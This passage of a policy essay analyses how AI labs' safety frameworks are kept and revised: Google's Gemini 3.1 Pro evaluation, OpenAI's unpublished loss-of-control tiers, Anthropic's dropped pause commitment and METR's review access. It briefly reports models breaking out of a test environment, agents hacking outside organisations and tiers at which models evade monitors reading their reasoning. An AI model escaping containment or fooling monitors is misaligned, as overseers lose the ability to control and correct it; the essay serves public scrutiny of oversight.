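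A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports a full evaluation under the framework "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model reached the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. It stayed below the warning thresholds in the other four areas. When the testers accounted for computing costs, Deep Think did considerably worse on the cyber tests than the ordinary mode.

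Gallagher tentatively infers from the timing that the updated Deep Think was already running on "an entirely new model", and that for seven days users had an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation. Mowshowitz states as fact that Deep Think ran on 3.1 Pro, and argues that this explains the size of the jump. 3.1 Pro's score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think supports both accounts. However, "entirely new" goes too far, because Google describes 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro.

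The inference is probably right, and if so, Google's first explanation was wrong or at least misleading. Google may still have tested the model before releasing it, because the card gives no date for the evaluation, which could have taken place before 12 February.

The week of silence did not break the framework either, because the rule on reassessment does not require Google to publish the result. In the disclosure section, Google says only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards have not dealt with. The duty to report publicly comes from the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline.

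### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which has legal force. OpenAI published it in May 2026 and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing danger.

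*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's framework as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in each category, with different safeguards for each tier. The Midas Project found no tiers in any category for three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The article reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

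OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It attaches no fixed list of safeguards to any tier and promises only "appropriate" ones. Harmful manipulation has no table of tiers because OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release, so a missing tier in that category is hardly a lapse.

OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" at each launch, in the system card or elsewhere, but it does not promise to name the tier. For cyberattacks, readers could work out the tier anyway, because OpenAI said Astra had reached the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of that level is nearly identical to that of Tier 3. The complaint about cyber risk is therefore only that OpenAI did not name the tier.

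The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. OpenAI writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of this risk, so it can't easily argue that the assessment was impracticable. Publishing the tier would also have given the public useful information. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that July, and readers could not learn from the system cards which tier the company thought those models fit.

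In September, OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents in almost the same words when it published the newer one in May.

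The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so ratings under it cannot replace the missing one. The Preparedness Framework does cover parts of the problem, including self-improvement and long-range autonomy. But OpenAI chose to list loss of control separately in the framework it wrote for SB 53, and promised to publish details of that assessment at launch. Unless it published them somewhere other than the system cards, it broke that commitment and probably also the law's requirement to follow that framework.

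OpenAI may have done the assessment without publishing the result. Nolan and Forlini write that OpenAI "has not assigned" tiers, but the evidence shows only that it had not published any by 14 September. Under the framework, OpenAI also records its results in a separate model report, where its staff could have assigned a tier. An investigator with the power to demand documents could quickly find out whether they did.

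### Enforcement

In California that investigator would be the attorney general, whose office had declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. The two complaints would require different cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex three months before it published the Frontier Governance Framework, so the February complaint depends on the Preparedness Framework and its disputed clause. The September complaint depends on whether a few pages exist and on a document that OpenAI has tied to SB 53.

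If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million. Gallagher had already argued in the spring that a maximum of $1 million per violation does little to deter a company worth $730 billion.

OpenAI has also promised to review the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months from the day California's SB 53 took effect, so the first review is due by the start of January 2027. If it finds that it has not followed the European Union's code of practice for AI, it promises to draw up a plan to correct this, but it makes no such promise for California.

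The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating the same two companies over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that this first test of its rules raises the question of whether they cover models that escape from a testing environment.

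## When a lab rewrites its framework

A lab that changes a rule before acting against it has not broken that rule. But if a lab drops each rule as soon as it becomes burdensome, the rules never constrained the lab. To tell whether a revision upholds the original commitment or undermines it, it helps to ask whether the lab announced the change, whether it made the change before the old rule would have applied, and whether it said plainly that the new rule was weaker.

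Anthropic's RSP is the best framework to apply these questions to because it had gone through nine versions by July 2026 and has a changelog at the back. That record also makes Anthropic's retreats easier to find than its rivals', so a long list of retreats is weak evidence that Anthropic is the least reliable lab.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In the changelog, which also appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic gave both figures and explained that the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The timing was more questionable, because Anthropic had already exceeded the three-month limit once.

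Anthropic was less frank elsewhere in the same entry. It had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on an existing model's answers. It mentioned this removal under a heading about having "clarified" which attackers its security standards covered.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not kept its promise. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was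 approaching those thresholds, and that the current policy had none.

Both were partly right. Version 2.2 listed the abilities that would require ASL-4, such as substantially helping a state's weapons programme. Anthropic wrote little about the safeguards beyond saying that security should stop theft by state-level attackers, and it left the details to a future update.

"Quietly" was too strong, however. Lovely amended his article to clarify that Anthropic's version-history page did not flag the removal, but that a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. The changelog also has an entry on it dated 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release. Anthropic wrote there that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. So the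 company announced the change in advance, but in a place where few people would look, and its own spokesperson had pointed Lovely to the October 2024 revision instead.

The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend, because Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections eight days later. ASL-3 security is supposed to stop most attackers, including employees, from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. Version 2.2 excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

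Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this might cover a large share of the technical staff. He doubted that a company could leave those employees out and still be well protected against organised criminals, since hackers commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. He suspected that Anthropic had lowered the old standard because it had failed to meet it, though he acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the standard but cost too much to keep up. He also thought that other companies' security commitments were mostly worse.

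Anthropic had argued in the changelog that amateurs seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get it by tricking a released model than by stealing one, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model than about theft. These are serious arguments for the exclusion, but Anthropic did not say how many employees it covered, which was Greenblatt's main question. Whether the change came in time depends on when the company decided that it could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Opus 4. If it decided this before 14 May, the old standard already applied, and Anthropic had to meet that standard or have an equivalent stopgap.

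### Escape clauses and the end of the pause

Until February 2026, the RSP's central rule was a duty to stop. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and the company could provide neither that nor an adequate stopgap. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place.

A footnote qualified this. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, notes that the 2023 version had allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency".

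OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This does fairly well on openness and timing, because readers of the framework can see in advance that the promise depends on other companies. The drawback is that OpenAI can loosen its rules because a competitor was careless.

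Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and adds more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

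Two conditional promises to delay remained in an appendix. Both concern models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can show that their risks are contained, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. It admitted that it would often lack the information to tell whether either condition held.

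Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on the day it took effect. It said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others went on. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to prepare the security those thresholds required without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down to a similar degree.

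Anthropic's record on describing the change plainly is mixed. It said in the introduction that the old policy had committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever others did, and that it was dropping that commitment. But the changelog entry is two sentences long and points to a blog post, whereas earlier entries list the changes one by one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also told Time magazine, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn."

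### Was the pause a promise?

Version 3.0 therefore does reasonably well on all three questions, but it removed the rule that many people cared about most. The dispute that followed was about whether they had been entitled to rely on that rule.

Karnofsky argued that a unilateral pause would do little good. He expected that, in the politics of 2026, it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He thought that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust himself to specify them in advance. Williams and Freund answer that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, though they accept that the problem of acting alone is real. Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign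 for a general pause. But even he thought that stopping because of the RSP would be a mistake, since Anthropic would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026 is the closest thing to a test, but it was too short to settle the question.

Karnofsky next argued that rigid rules distort judgment. Under the old RSP, crossing a threshold could force the company into very expensive measures or a halt, and he said this created pressure to play down models' capabilities. But he reported that teams across the company had built defences against misuse because of the firm ASL-3 target, and would not have built them otherwise. He concluded that targets work when they are ambitious but achievable.

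Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubted that softer goals would produce the same effort, because a company looks less bad when it misses a goal than when it breaks a promise. If crossing a threshold has no consequences, staff have less reason to deny that it has been crossed, but outsiders also have less reason to care. Having someone other than the lab judge whether a threshold has been crossed would address the pressure to deny it while keeping the consequences.

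Finally, Karnofsky said that the RSP was always open to revision, and that he had expected the first version of something so new to change dramatically. The RSP did allow for revision, with the board approving changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. There is less support in the text for expecting dramatic change. In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic presented its new flexibility as compatible with "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that this commitment would remain even as the details changed.

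According to Habryka, Anthropic's staff had encouraged that conclusion. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, and some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He exempted Karnofsky, whose account he considered consistent over time. Those conversations were private, but Habryka also cited a public exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had replied that the conditions "are very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy".

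Hubinger replied that he had only been answering the critic's claim that the policy did not state where the lines were. The policy did state them, and he had not said that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair account of the literal exchange, but Mowshowitz and Habryka both read his original comment as defending a real commitment.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gave better evidence. He supported version 3.0 and agreed that Habryka had chosen a bad example, but he wrote that the first RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgment and included himself among those at fault, and he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

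Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, and that admitting this early was more honest than breaking the promise later. But people had relied on the promise, some when choosing where to work, and he argued that a company can be right to break its word and still have to accept the consequences. He wanted Anthropic to stop calling its plans commitments and say that it "intends" to carry them out. He also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause really hurt the company.

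Most of this is compatible with Karnofsky's case. The right to revise is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic violated its policy, but not to the charge that the company benefited because people thought its commitments were firmer than the text justified. Thomas's account makes that second charge hard to dismiss.

### What replaced the pause

In place of the pause, Anthropic offered more information about its risks and plans. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It described the goals as "not hard commitments" but said it would openly grade its progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it could not reach it.

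Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, unlike in system cards, it must assess the overall level of risk, include some models that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If its case relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

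Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered one of the extremely capable models described above and Anthropic had heavily redacted it. Anthropic would judge whether both conditions were met.

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Some amendments tightened it. The Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public report. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its conditional promises do not cover. Because this states an attitude, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

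Other amendments loosened the policy. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. It also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research, which counts as crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level. It explained both changes in the changelog, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on revisions to the policy.

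### METR inside Anthropic

Outside review then went further than the RSP required. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

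METR had reviewed part of the August report under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

With the new access, METR could check Anthropic's reasoning against internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for automated research a week before 15 July, and outsiders cannot tell whether the older wording would have led to a different conclusion.

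As a condition of the access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, so readers get a second opinion from people who have seen the evidence, but they cannot check most of that evidence themselves.

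### Do legal duties reward thin frameworks?

In The Midas Project's newsletter, Gallagher uses Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to argue that a legal duty to follow a framework rewards companies for promising little in it. The incentive is real because Anthropic can be fined for breaking a precise promise in the compliance framework, while breaking the same promise in its RSP, which it calls "voluntary", risks only its reputation.

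But Anthropic's compliance framework has to cover some risks that its RSP no longer does. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the RSP dropped all three without explanation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, also written for SB 53, was precise enough for the Midas Project to base a complaint on it. The law also does not account for the end of the pause. Thomas recalled that staff were already discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, eight months before California enacted SB 53.

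Anthropic's experience supports Dean Ball's defence of SB 53's flexibility, since by Karnofsky's account the company could not have met its own ASL-4 goals in time. That is a good reason to let companies choose and update their safeguards, but a weaker reason to accept a framework that attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, because the attorney general then has little to enforce. Anthropic's document shows that the law permits such a framework, though not that Anthropic would have bound itself more tightly without the law.

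Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, reported weakened commitments. Version 3.0 cannot explain all of the weakening, since OpenAI added its escape clause ten months before that version came out.
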